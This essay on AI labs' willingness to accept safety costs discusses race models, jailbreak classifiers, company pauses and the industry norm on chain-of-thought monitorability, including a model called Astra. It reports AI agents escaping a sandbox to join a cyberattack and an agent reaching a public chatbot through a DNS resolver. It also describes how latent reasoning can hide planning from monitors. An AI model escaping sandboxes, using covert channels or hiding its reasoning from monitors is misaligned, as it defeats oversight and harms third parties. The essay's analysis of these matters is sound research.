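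Players who were behind also chose Unsafe more often, though this evidence is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. The effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.11), and it did not hold for players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves. People playing for small sums online may also behave differently from company boards. Still, the result is a reason not to rely too much on the second team being as cautious as it is in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where it holds back because it fears a disaster.

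### How long a delay is worth accepting

Gan's payoff formula can also give a rough limit on the penalty a developer would accept, although Gan does not use it this way. Suppose a restriction delays one of three labs by M months and makes that lab's own systems completely safe, which is generous. It removes a third of the industry's cumulative hazard H. The lab comes out ahead if

H / 3 > 0.0025 M + ln( 2 / (1 + 3p) ), where p = 1 / (1 + 2e^(0.075M))

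The first term on the right is the loss from waiting, and the second is the loss from having a smaller chance, p, of winning the prize. If all three labs adopt the restriction, each keeps its one-in-three chance, all of H disappears, and only the loss from waiting remains. The table shows the longest delay that passes each test, for different beliefs about how dangerous the race is.

| Risk of catastrophe if all three labs race | Longest delay one lab would accept alone | Longest delay under a common rule |
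|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 months | 3.5 years |
| 25% | 3.5 months | 10 years |
| 50% | 8.6 months | 23 years |
| 75% | 19 months | 46 years |

A ban that cut a model's time horizon to one hour would carry an estimated penalty of about 17 months. A lab acting alone would accept a penalty that large only if it thought a catastrophe was much more likely than not. If it put the risk at 25%, it would accept three or four months, and less if the restriction made its systems only somewhat safer.

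These figures depend heavily on how much the prize rewards speed. The table uses Gan's main value of κ throughout, but in Gan's version of the 25% case, κ is about an eighth as large, and a single lab would accept about 17 months. A developer that cared about the harm to everyone else, not just its own stake, would also accept more.

The figures for a common rule are too high to take literally. Gan's formula leaves out the income a company needs while it waits, and companies with debts could not survive a delay of many years. It also leaves out competitors whom the rule doesn't bind. Even after correcting for these omissions, developers could probably bear a much larger penalty together than any could alone, perhaps ten or more times as large.

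Developers can bear a smaller penalty when some of their competitors are not bound by the rule. If a rule bound every American developer but no Chinese one, the Americans as a group would be like the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model, able to give up their lead and perhaps somewhat more. The best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, are about four months behind the best closed ones. A national rule that set its developers back by much more than four months would give the lead to developers it did not cover.

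The penalty also has to stay within these limits as models improve. If restricted models improve only as fast as models that answer without a chain of thought, they fall a further 0.6 months behind every month. A lab willing to fall 3.5 months behind would then reach that limit in about six months, even if it started level with its rivals. A single developer could keep to a generous cap on opaque serial depth until recurrent depth or latent reasoning put a rival more than a few months ahead.

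## Safety costs that AI developers have accepted, and those they dropped

If Gan's race model is roughly right, a developer acting alone would accept a delay of only a few months unless it thought a catastrophe was quite likely. The sacrifices AI companies have made for safety offer a check on this. Since 2022 they have accepted lower test scores, extra computation, needless refusals and halted training runs. Nearly all of these sacrifices were small or brief, and engineers soon reduced several of them. The companies have been much less willing to keep promises that set no limit on what they might have to give up.

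### Lower test scores

Some of the earliest performance losses that developers measured from alignment training came from training on human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training steers the model toward the ones they prefer. OpenAI's first version of InstructGPT got worse at some standard tests of question answering and translation. Leike explains in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that OpenAI recovered most but not all of the loss by mixing text from the original training into the new training, so that the model kept training on its older skills while it learned to follow instructions. Anthropic, DeepMind and Google studied the same effect, and alignment training sometimes raised test scores.

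Leike also describes a developer that may have lost users by being careful. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with restrictions that hindered some legitimate uses. Two competitors, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, launched with fewer restrictions and became more popular. The products differed in other ways too, so the restrictions may not have been why.

### Filters that became cheaper

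A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to help with something it was trained to refuse, such as making a chemical weapon. Anthropic's main defence is a set of classifiers, separate models that screen conversations and block dangerous material. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from a written list of what is and isn't allowed.

An early prototype of Anthropic's jailbreak classifiers refused too many harmless requests and used a lot of computation, according to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the improved version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but still increased computation by 23.7% and made Claude refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless requests. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the paper on the next version, these drawbacks limited how practical the system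 was to deploy.

Anthropic's researchers then replaced the separate filters for prompts and answers with one that reads both together, which more than halved the number of successful jailbreaks but took 50% more computation. To save computation, they put a simpler filter in front of it, so that the combined filter examines only the exchanges that the first one flags as suspicious. They reduced the first filter's computation further by having it read Claude's internal activity, which the model has to compute anyway.

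The finished system adds about 1% to computing costs. In a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, it refused 0.05% of harmless requests, compared with 0.38% for the earlier system. It is also harder to break. Testers made 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours and found one serious vulnerability, but no jailbreak that worked across many kinds of request.

Within about a year, the overhead had fallen from nearly 25% to about 1%. InstructGPT's worse translations and Claude's needless refusals were side effects, so engineers could reduce them and keep the safety measures. They couldn't do the same with a ban on deliberation, because the ban is meant to remove that ability.

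### One model, sold with and without safeguards

Anthropic has also kept some of its models' abilities from most customers. In early April 2026, it released Claude Mythos Preview only to a restricted group, as *Behold Mythos!* recounts. General customers waited about two months for a model of that class.

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes how Anthropic ended the wait for a public release on June 9. The company gave Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, and sold everyone else Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model with more safeguards. When a customer asks Fable for certain kinds of help with cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation (training another model on its outputs), the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic set the safeguards cautiously, knowing they would catch some harmless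 requests, and reported that they were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

Anthropic kept the arrangement for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and Fable's base price stayed at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic also kept the arrangement for version 5.2 in November.

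This is a loss of capability for some people. A security researcher without access to Mythos gets worse help than the model could give. But Anthropic probably loses little, because most customers seldom ask for these things and it can still provide the capability to vetted organizations. Blocking distillation also protects Anthropic from rivals who want to copy its model.

The two-month wait was a bigger sacrifice because it affected every kind of work. Anthropic was far enough ahead to accept it. When it released the model, it reported higher scores than OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's models on every benchmark. The leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model also gives up part of its lead for safety.

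### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on July 20, 2026, describes a model that the company trained for long-running tasks and released to some of its staff. The model failed in ways that OpenAI's tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests.

On the same day, OpenAI discovered a much worse problem. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that thousands of the company's AI agents had broken out of a sandbox, a sealed test environment. Hundreds of them had joined a cyberattack on Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI later acknowledged dozens more incidents, some of which affected government websites in the United States and Australia.

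OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, gives the attack as one reason for a two-week pause. The other was early evidence that Astra, then still in development, might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability, which under OpenAI's rules requires safeguards even before release. The company stopped three kinds of work:

- Right after the attack, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a limited, more secure way to run code, then decided case by case what else could restart.
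- For two weeks, it stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models that it meant to release.
- It put its largest planned run of reinforcement learning on hold. That run was still on hold on August 18, as were many other jobs involving Astra, and OpenAI gave no date for restarting them. It moved safety and alignment work to the new, more secure systems first.

Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor, carried on without such a pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that the company said its own safeguards prevent the kind of behaviour that might require one.

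OpenAI's new security measures proved insufficient. On September 20, during an information-search test, an agent that was supposed to have no internet access found that it could reach a DNS resolver, a service that translates web addresses into numerical ones, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and running its most capable models until it had closed the gap and tested the system further. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use on October 1. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* lists the new conditions, which include a ban on internet access while frontier models are being trained.

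These delays were short compared with the penalty for a ban on deliberation. Even if each pause had held up all of OpenAI's work, which it didn't, the time horizon of its models would have been about 9% longer without the two-week pause and about 17% longer without both pauses, at METR's doubling time of 3.6 months. Suspending the training run may have set OpenAI back more. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research", and *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the company believes its pausing hurts it competitively. Even so, it has since put Astra on sale.

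Both pauses also followed visible failures that OpenAI could not ignore. A company that has attacked another company's computers has legal and commercial reasons to stop, whatever it thinks about long-term risk. The pauses are therefore weak evidence that a company would give up sales over learned optimization, which inspectors can't yet detect reliably.

### A fifth of the computation

The August measures included a burden that was meant to continue. OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and testing in which models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above use tools. Small detectors read the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to larger AI systems, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. If staff can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the work.

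This monitoring adds computation equal to roughly 20% of what OpenAI monitors. Leike thought a performance tax of 10% might already be prohibitive. But The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that the overhead applies to internal work and that OpenAI doesn't intend to bill customers for it. Customers therefore have no reason to switch to a competitor over it.

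A tax that is high in percentage terms can also add little to the total cost of developing a model. Leike gives the example of alignment work that would cost 1% as much as developing a new model. A 1,000% tax on that work would raise its cost to only 11% of the development cost.

A 20% overhead delays a developer by about six weeks if its computing power grows fivefold a year, the rate that Redwood Research assumed for training runs. Six weeks is an upper limit because OpenAI doesn't monitor all of its computation, and the delay doesn't grow as long as the overhead stays at the same percentage.

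### Promises that depend on competitors

AI companies publish frameworks that set out which safeguards a dangerous model would require. Some of these commitments now depend on what other companies do.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in the version from 2025, covers the case in which a rival releases a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI then "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" that it requires for that type of danger. Its reason is that the rival would already have raised the risk to the world, which limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. It would first have to confirm rigorously that the rival had done this. It also sets three conditions:

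- The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change.
- OpenAI must stay more protective than the rival, and share information that supports this claim.

These conditions would stop OpenAI from quietly relaxing a safeguard, but they wouldn't protect a ban on deliberation for long. If OpenAI made such a ban one of its safeguards, it could immediately point to major rivals that already sell models that plan. The more such models there were, the easier it would be to argue that one more added little risk. OpenAI could then replace the ban with a much weaker rule and still be stricter than its competitors. The company is now rewriting the framework, so the clause may change.

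Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability (GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). Anthropic dropped this commitment on February 24, 2026.

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." Its reason is a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen but seems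 likely enough to prepare for, so it gave up the commitment before competition had made it hard to keep.

Anthropic's remaining promises depend on its position relative to its competitors. They apply to models that could replace all of its research staff at a competitive cost, or that dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay as long as necessary to make a strong safety case, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If all the competitors with such models have strong safeguards, Anthropic will match them, delaying if necessary. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it at similar or lower cost, but won't necessarily delay. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances.

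The promise about a lead again resembles the leader's strategy in the race models, since Anthropic would stop delaying when its lead ran out.

Competition isn't the only explanation for the revision. A lead author of the new policy writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. Anthropic had also loosened its rules before for reasons unrelated to competition. In 2024, for example, it doubled the interval between full assessments to six months because three months left its teams too little time to improve their tests. Still, an Anthropic executive quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* gave competition as part of the reason for dropping the pledge to pause, saying that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The article adds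 that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

Anthropic did retain a commitment to maintain filters at least as robust as its first constitutional classifiers, whatever its competitors do. Meeting that commitment uses about 1% of computation, while the promise to pause could have led to losses of any size.

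### Size, duration and type

| Safety measure | Cost | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT's training on human feedback | Lower scores on some tests | Until OpenAI recovered most of the loss |
| Anthropic's improved first classifiers | 23.7% more computation | About a year, then about 1% |
| Restricted release of Mythos Preview | Later sales to general customers | About two months |
| Fable's safeguards | A weaker model answers in under 5% of sessions | Since June 2026 |
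| OpenAI's monitoring | About 20% of the computation monitored | Since August 2026 |
| OpenAI's pauses | Some frontier training and internal use | Two weeks, then 11 days |
| OpenAI's bar on internet access in frontier training | Unknown | Since October 2026 |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause | No upper limit | September 2023 to February 2026 |

The table mostly supports the conclusion that companies accept limited overhead and short delays, but not a lasting loss of capability. The limits are somewhat higher than a few percent or a few weeks. OpenAI accepted a 20% overhead where customers wouldn't notice it, and Anthropic accepted a two-month delay when it was ahead.

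OpenAI's bar on internet access during frontier model training is the best counterexample. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, describes it as a new rule, not a temporary stop, and OpenAI adopted it without waiting for its competitors. The rule could make models worse at work that involves the live web, but OpenAI can probably recover much of the loss by training on stored copies of websites, and it can still sell models that browse. The rule is only two months old, and OpenAI hasn't yet had to keep it while a competitor gained an advantage by training with internet access.

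Fable's safeguards are a counterexample too, since they have withheld abilities from most customers through three versions. But they affect only a few kinds of request, while planning is useful for nearly all valuable work.

These cases come mainly from two companies. They probably make safety measures seem less burdensome than they are, because a company that found a measure too burdensome would usually not adopt it and might never mention it.

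Both companies' frameworks treat a model's weakness as a possible argument for its safety. OpenAI lists a lack of autonomous ability among the reasons why a misaligned model might be unable to cause severe harm. Anthropic says that an early case against sabotage could rely heavily on what its models can't do. But neither company promises to keep a model weak so that the argument stays true, which a ban on deliberation would require of developers. The ban would impose a permanent delay, estimated at 17 months, which is about eight times as long as the wait for a Mythos-class model.

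A limit on hidden reasoning is more like the bar on internet access than Anthropic's old pledge, because for now it puts developers at little disadvantage. If competitors gained a growing advantage by ignoring the limit, it would start to resemble the pledge, because nobody could predict how large the disadvantage would eventually become.

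## The industry norm against hidden reasoning and OpenAI's Astra

AI companies have come close to adopting only the weaker of the two restrictions on learned optimization, a limit on hidden reasoning. Since mid-2025, researchers at competing companies have recommended designs that keep long reasoning in readable text. In September 2026, a news report revealed that OpenAI had built GPT-6 Astra with a technique that moves some of the reasoning out of the text. The Astra case is the closest thing so far to a test of whether such a restriction lasts once a developer can gain by loosening it.

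### What the norm asked for

The norm goes back to July 2025, when Korbak and colleagues published their paper on monitoring chains of thought. Its 41 authors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. One was Evan Hubinger, first author of the 2019 paper on mesa-optimizers, and another was Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

The paper gives two reasons why a model might think out loud. It may have to on a hard task, because it has nowhere else to keep its intermediate results, but on an easier task it may do so only out of habit. Habit is a weaker safeguard for monitoring, since a model with something to hide could stop writing out its reasoning when it doesn't need to. Whether a model needs to depends on its architecture, so the paper lists designs that allow latent reasoning among the threats to monitoring.

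The paper's recommendations were mild. Developers should measure how well people can monitor their models, publish the results, and consider them when deciding what to train and release. A developer with a new architecture that lacked a readable chain of thought "might consider whether to proceed" and then explain its decision in the system card, the safety document that accompanies a model. The authors wrote as individuals and didn't commit their employers to anything. They also warned that firm promises to preserve the chain of thought in its current form could hinder better safety methods, such as training that corrects a model's reasoning directly.

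The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, turned this into advice for the whole industry. Its January 2026 *Issue Brief* recommends that "all else equal" developers prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for long serial reasoning, until researchers can understand a model's internals about as well as its text. For example, a developer might turn down a change that made a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much harder to read. The brief adds that other considerations may override its recommendations.

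The norm was never a binding commitment. It set no maximum depth and assigned no one to check compliance. The words "all else equal" also remove most of its force when a design with hidden reasoning performs better or costs less. The Forum acknowledged that commercial pressure could end the monitoring it wanted to protect.

Companies followed some of the advice on measurement. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* introduced a set of tests in December 2025, and *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) released most of the datasets the following April. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes four indicators that developers should publish, covering the quality of the written reasoning and how much it helps a monitor. Between them, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had reported all four indicators, but none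 had reported all four on its own.

### How recurrent depth saves money

In a standard transformer, each token passes through every layer once, and each layer has its own parameters. With recurrent depth, some of the layers form a loop, and the data passes through them repeatedly before continuing to the end of the network.

Suppose a model has 60 layers and the middle 20 run three times. Each token then goes through 20 + (3 × 20) + 20 = 100 layer-steps. The model can do two-thirds more serial computation before it outputs each token, with the same number of parameters.

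This saves money in two ways. First, the chips have fewer parameters to store and read than in a conventional model of the same depth, which would need 100 layers' worth. Hashim says the technique gets more performance out of a smaller, cheaper model. Second, the model may write fewer tokens, because it gets further in each pass. Tokens are expensive because the model has to run its whole network for each one and can't start on the next until it has finished the last.

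The looped model in this example does 1.67 times as much arithmetic per token as the standard model, so it does less overall if it needs fewer than 60% as many tokens. If the standard model wrote 10,000 tokens to solve a problem, it would use 600,000 layer-steps. If the looped model solved it in 4,000 tokens, it would use 400,000, a third less, and would probably finish sooner. These numbers are invented, and there is no public data on how much looping reduces the number of tokens a frontier model writes.

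A looped model saves tokens, and developers have reason to want that saving. Kahn (2026), in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, notes that many businesses are complaining about what the most advanced models cost. But a monitor would have read some of the saved tokens, so a developer that cuts its costs this way leaves its safety staff with less evidence.

The main worry is how far developers could take the technique. Looping three times is not very different from having somewhat more layers, but a model that looped hundreds of times before each token could do much of its planning without writing any of it down. Researchers call this kind of internal reasoning "neuralese".

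### The reaction to Astra

The Information published *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* on September 1, 2026, shortly before Astra's release. It reported that an innovative technique had improved the model's performance and would cause Astra and models like it to reveal less of their thinking. The technique was recurrent depth, which OpenAI had used in part of the model.

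Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who now runs an AI standards nonprofit, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry". Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who also co-wrote the 2025 paper, thought it might be the worst development for AI safety so far. Critics also pointed out that investigators had relied on chains of thought to work out how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face in July.

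Pachocki replied within hours. He said that the depth of OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, and that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". He did not deny that Astra used recurrence. He conceded that monitoring was getting harder, but said the reasons did not depend on architecture and promised to explain further.

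GPT-4 came out in March 2023, three and a half years before Astra. At the ordinary growth rate that Redwood estimates, opaque serial depth would have doubled in that time. If Pachocki's figure of a factor of two is right, Astra is probably no deeper than a conventional model would have become by now, and it still has to write out much of its reasoning. A cap on opaque serial depth with any reasonable room for growth would have allowed Astra.

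Nobody had written down what the norm prohibited, so whether OpenAI broke it depends on how the norm is interpreted. OpenAI complied if the norm was against making models much deeper, but not if it was against using loops at all. The Forum's wording arguably permits Astra, since the model still needs a chain of thought for long serial reasoning.

Several of the experts Kahn spoke to were less worried about Astra itself than that other companies might copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, took a similar view in a post quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. He wasn't much worried about a model with twice GPT-4's effective number of layers, but he thought the risk of a slippery slope to many loops was very bad.

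Astra's success could encourage rivals to imitate it. In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, Raschka (2026) called Astra the best model he had used, and it beat its predecessor in nearly every category. Rivals can't tell how much recurrent depth contributed to this success, but they know that a leading model uses it.

The norm had some effect. Public criticism led OpenAI's chief scientist to release a technical figure the same day, and OpenAI researchers said publicly that the company had limited its use of loops to keep the model's reasoning legible. So the company seems to have given up some potential performance for the sake of monitoring. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much, so this case is weak evidence of how large a capability penalty the company would accept.

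### Why Astra is harder to monitor

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with Astra on September 3, acknowledged that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK's AI Security Institute confirmed this, according to The Stack. OpenAI also reported that Astra was better aligned on other measures. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, for example, monitors flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often as they had with Sol. Both findings can be true, but a model that reveals less may also give a monitor less to flag.

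The cause of the decline is still uncertain. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* reports the view of Tomek Korbak, first author of the 2025 paper, who had since joined OpenAI. He attributed the decline to the model's greater intelligence and not to changes in its architecture. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, gave three reasons a few days later:

- Models now mix their private reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and software tools. Developers have to supervise those messages, and the supervision can affect the reasoning too.
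- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning, and at manipulating it.
- Better initial training has made models much more capable even when they write no reasoning at all.

*Astra is hard to monitor* argues that greater capability probably doesn't explain the whole drop. The drop was larger than earlier trends suggested, and as far as the essay's author knows, nobody had predicted it. Recurrent depth presumably contributed, and OpenAI may have changed other parts of the training. The essay also argues that people should hope OpenAI is wrong, because a developer could reverse a design choice that caused the drop, but every developer will run into the same problem if intelligence caused it.

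Two months later, OpenAI published a fuller study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). It examined two abilities that make monitoring harder: solving problems without a chain of thought and controlling what goes into one. Some architectural changes made models better at solving problems without a chain of thought, and so did lower perplexity, which means the model predicted text better after its initial training. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control over the chain of thought. OpenAI concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

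The study confirms that architecture can matter, but it doesn't show that it mattered for Astra. The finding about perplexity is probably more important for the future of the norm. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gathers further evidence that lower perplexity goes with more unwritten reasoning, and asks all frontier developers to publish the relationship for their own models. Every developer tries to reduce perplexity, because it makes models better at almost everything. Developers could therefore fully comply with a limit on depth while their models became steadily harder to monitor.

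Companies may respond by relying less on the chain of thought. According to draganover, OpenAI and Anthropic are both discussing ways to move beyond it. The Forum also recommends against training the chain of thought to look nice, but Anthropic accidentally put training pressure on its models' written reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* cites the company's own risk report for this.

### Rules about results and rules about design

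Several people at OpenAI responded to the dispute by calling for a commitment that would bind all the leading developers. Korbak wrote that the day a frontier lab trains a frontier-scale recurrent model would be one of the darkest in the current era of AI, and that he would love the labs to commit to never doing so. He evidently didn't think Astra was such a model, so even this commitment would need a definition of "recurrent". Jasmine Wang, who co-wrote the 2025 paper with Korbak, also wanted a shared standard against neuralese.

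Others thought this was the wrong thing to promise. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI argued that the chain of thought was always too fragile to be a long-term foundation for safety, and that efforts to understand models should go far beyond it. His colleague Micah Carroll proposed shared limits on how hard a model may be to monitor, which would let developers choose how to meet them.

A rule about outcomes could let a company use a new model, even internally, only if tests showed that the model could not carry out a difficult act of sabotage without a monitor catching it. Testers would push the model to do its best, perhaps with some extra training. The monitor could use the model's written reasoning, actions, internal activity or anything else the company uses in practice.

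The best argument for an outcome rule is that it addresses the danger itself. Hidden reasoning matters mainly because it could let a model do harm undetected, and a model can get better at hiding harm for many reasons besides its architecture. If OpenAI's explanation of Astra is right, a rule about architecture would have missed most of the decline. An outcome rule could also limit capabilities less, since a developer could adopt a cheaper design once it learned how to monitor that design. Companies would then have a commercial reason to invest in monitoring.

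Some evidence suggests that monitoring can work without readable text. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) compared small models that reason in words with small models that use latent reasoning. The study added a hint, such as "I think the answer is 1020 but I'm curious to hear what you think", to maths problems and general-knowledge questions. A monitor then had to tell whether the hint had changed the model's answer. The study also ran each question without the hint, so that the monitor's verdict could be checked.

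Latent reasoning was not necessarily harder to monitor. The type of task and how much of the model's internals the monitor could see mattered more than whether the model reasoned in words. The most consistently good monitor was a probe that read the model's internal activity as it answered, and it worked for both latent and written reasoning. Written reasoning helped on maths, where a model that had copied the hint often wrote working that didn't lead to its answer.

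This is encouraging, but far from the problem a frontier developer faces. The models had about a billion parameters, and the researchers had trained them to exploit hints. The monitors that worked best had learned from examples labelled with the right answer, which an inspector would not have for a kind of sabotage she has never seen. Even in this experiment, monitors became less reliable on a different set of general-knowledge questions.

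The same experiment gives limited evidence of how much capability a developer would lose by restricting hidden reasoning. On the maths problems, the model that reasoned in words got 62% right without hints, the two latent models got about 56%, and a model with no reasoning got 26%. On the general-knowledge questions, the latent models did slightly better than the model that reasoned in words. So at this scale, a developer that limited hidden reasoning would lose no accuracy on maths and would mainly give up the savings from shorter reasoning. The balance could easily be different in a frontier model.

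Developers may also be able to repair a chain of thought that has become less useful for monitoring. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its written reasoning carries information about its output. The method was tested on three models that had become harder to monitor, one of them through training that compressed its reasoning, and it improved monitoring in all three. A company that failed an outcome test would then have a fix that takes less work than starting again. But none of the three models had become opaque because of its architecture. If a model can do its planning in a loop, more informative text might not reveal the plan.

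The best argument for a rule about architecture is that, like a depth limit, it applies before training, when the design is still easy to change. If a finished model fails an outcome test, going back to the old architecture means repeating the training run. The company is more likely to do a little extra training, improve its monitor somewhat and declare the problem solved.

Evidence of a problem may also arrive late. A new architecture might make little difference to unwritten reasoning at first but speed up its growth. Suppose an older design and a looped one can both solve maths problems of up to nine minutes without a chain of thought. This limit doubles every nine months for the older design and every six months for the looped one. After nine months, the limits are 18 and 25 minutes, a gap that could easily be an error in the tests. After 18 months, they are 36 and 72 minutes, a gap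 that is clear even if the measurements are rough. By then the developer might have built several models on the looped design and have no up-to-date alternative.

An outcome test also covers only the kinds of misbehaviour testers have thought of, while people reading a chain of thought sometimes find things they weren't looking for.

Developers come to depend more on a design as the evidence against it gets stronger. This commercial pressure weakens the usual reply that companies won't give up a profitable design over a theoretical worry and will be easier to persuade once a test has shown harm, though the reply has some merit.

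The architectural version of the rule seems more likely to survive competition, because rivals can check it early and have less room to argue about the result. Developers could add an outcome commitment to cover models that get better at unwritten reasoning without a design change.

OpenAI has made a vague version of the outcome commitment. Gizmodo reports that OpenAI promises in Astra's system card not to accept further degradation of monitoring "beyond a limit", but that the company doesn't say what the limit is. A rival deciding whether to show similar restraint can't rely on a limit it doesn't know. Pachocki wants mandatory safety standards that outside auditors, governments or international bodies would enforce.

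### Redwood's proposal to disclose depth

Outsiders could not settle the argument about Astra because they had only a news report and a few posts by OpenAI staff. Even Pachocki's figure, "within a factor of two", was hard to use because it was a comparison with GPT-4, whose architecture OpenAI did not disclose when it released the model.

A week after the model's release, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) set out what companies could publish instead. It doesn't ask them to accept any limit. It asks for three things:

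- **Depth.** Companies would report the range of opaque serial depth across their models, and an outside evaluator would verify the figures.
- **Evidence on monitoring.** Companies would publish what they know about how architecture and training affect monitoring, and outside experts would see the unredacted results and run their own tests. In one type of test, a model tries to complete a secret task without a monitor noticing, first with a simple instruction, then with a carefully optimized one, then after training for the purpose.
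- **A policy.** Each company would say which designs it considers risky, what evidence would change its mind, and how it weighs performance against monitoring.

The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including research prototypes never meant for sale. Redwood includes prototypes because a company can abandon an opaque architecture more easily early in its development. Evaluators wouldn't need to see the designs, since interviews with employees could be enough if staff had a way to report false statements to the evaluators.

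Because depth gives little information about what agents pass to each other, Redwood also wants companies to describe how their agents communicate. Companies could also report, instead of depth or alongside it, whether a new method improves a model's unwritten reasoning much more than it improves the model overall.

Some reporting may already be compulsory in Europe. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, explains that the EU's code of practice turns the kind of report the 2025 paper recommended into a filing to the EU's AI Office. But a filing to a regulator doesn't necessarily inform the competitors who are deciding whether to add loops of their own.

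Public disclosure would help with that decision, because mutual restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model often depends on how soon each firm sees the other speed up. Redwood suggests reporting about every six months, and possibly also whenever a new method makes a near-frontier model significantly deeper. Reports on new methods matter more for restraint, because a developer could gain a lead in six months that its rivals can't easily close.

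Companies have reason to refuse, because the reports would give away some intellectual property, as Redwood admits. Achiam objected to the news coverage of Astra on similar grounds, arguing that publishing a frontier developer's technical methods helps others catch up. If a verified report showed that the leading model had tripled its depth, the public would have a warning, but every competitor would also learn that more loops were worth trying.

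## Restoring planning in a restricted model by distillation and fine-tuning

If a developer releases a model that complies with a ban on deliberation, a competitor or customer can restore deliberation by training it on the written reasoning of a model that deliberates. In one published case, training on 1,000 examples with about $14 of computing nearly doubled a model's score on competition maths. A developer can guard against this by keeping the parameters private and selling only access. But open-weight models now handle more than half of the tokens on some platforms, and nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded.

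### What it costs to teach a model to reason

In distillation of reasoning, a student model learns by imitating a stronger model, the teacher. The teacher solves a set of problems and writes out its working, and training then makes the student more likely to produce the same text, one token at a time. The student doesn't have to discover by trial and error that checking an answer or abandoning a bad approach helps, because the text it imitates contains many examples of both.

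*DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) reported the best-known distillation results. DeepSeek collected about 800,000 examples, three quarters of them reasoning, and trained six smaller open models on them. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students, the model with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6% of the problems. The same base model solved only 47.0% after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning without a teacher. Even the smallest distilled model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9%, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o, a much larger model that doesn't reason before it answers.

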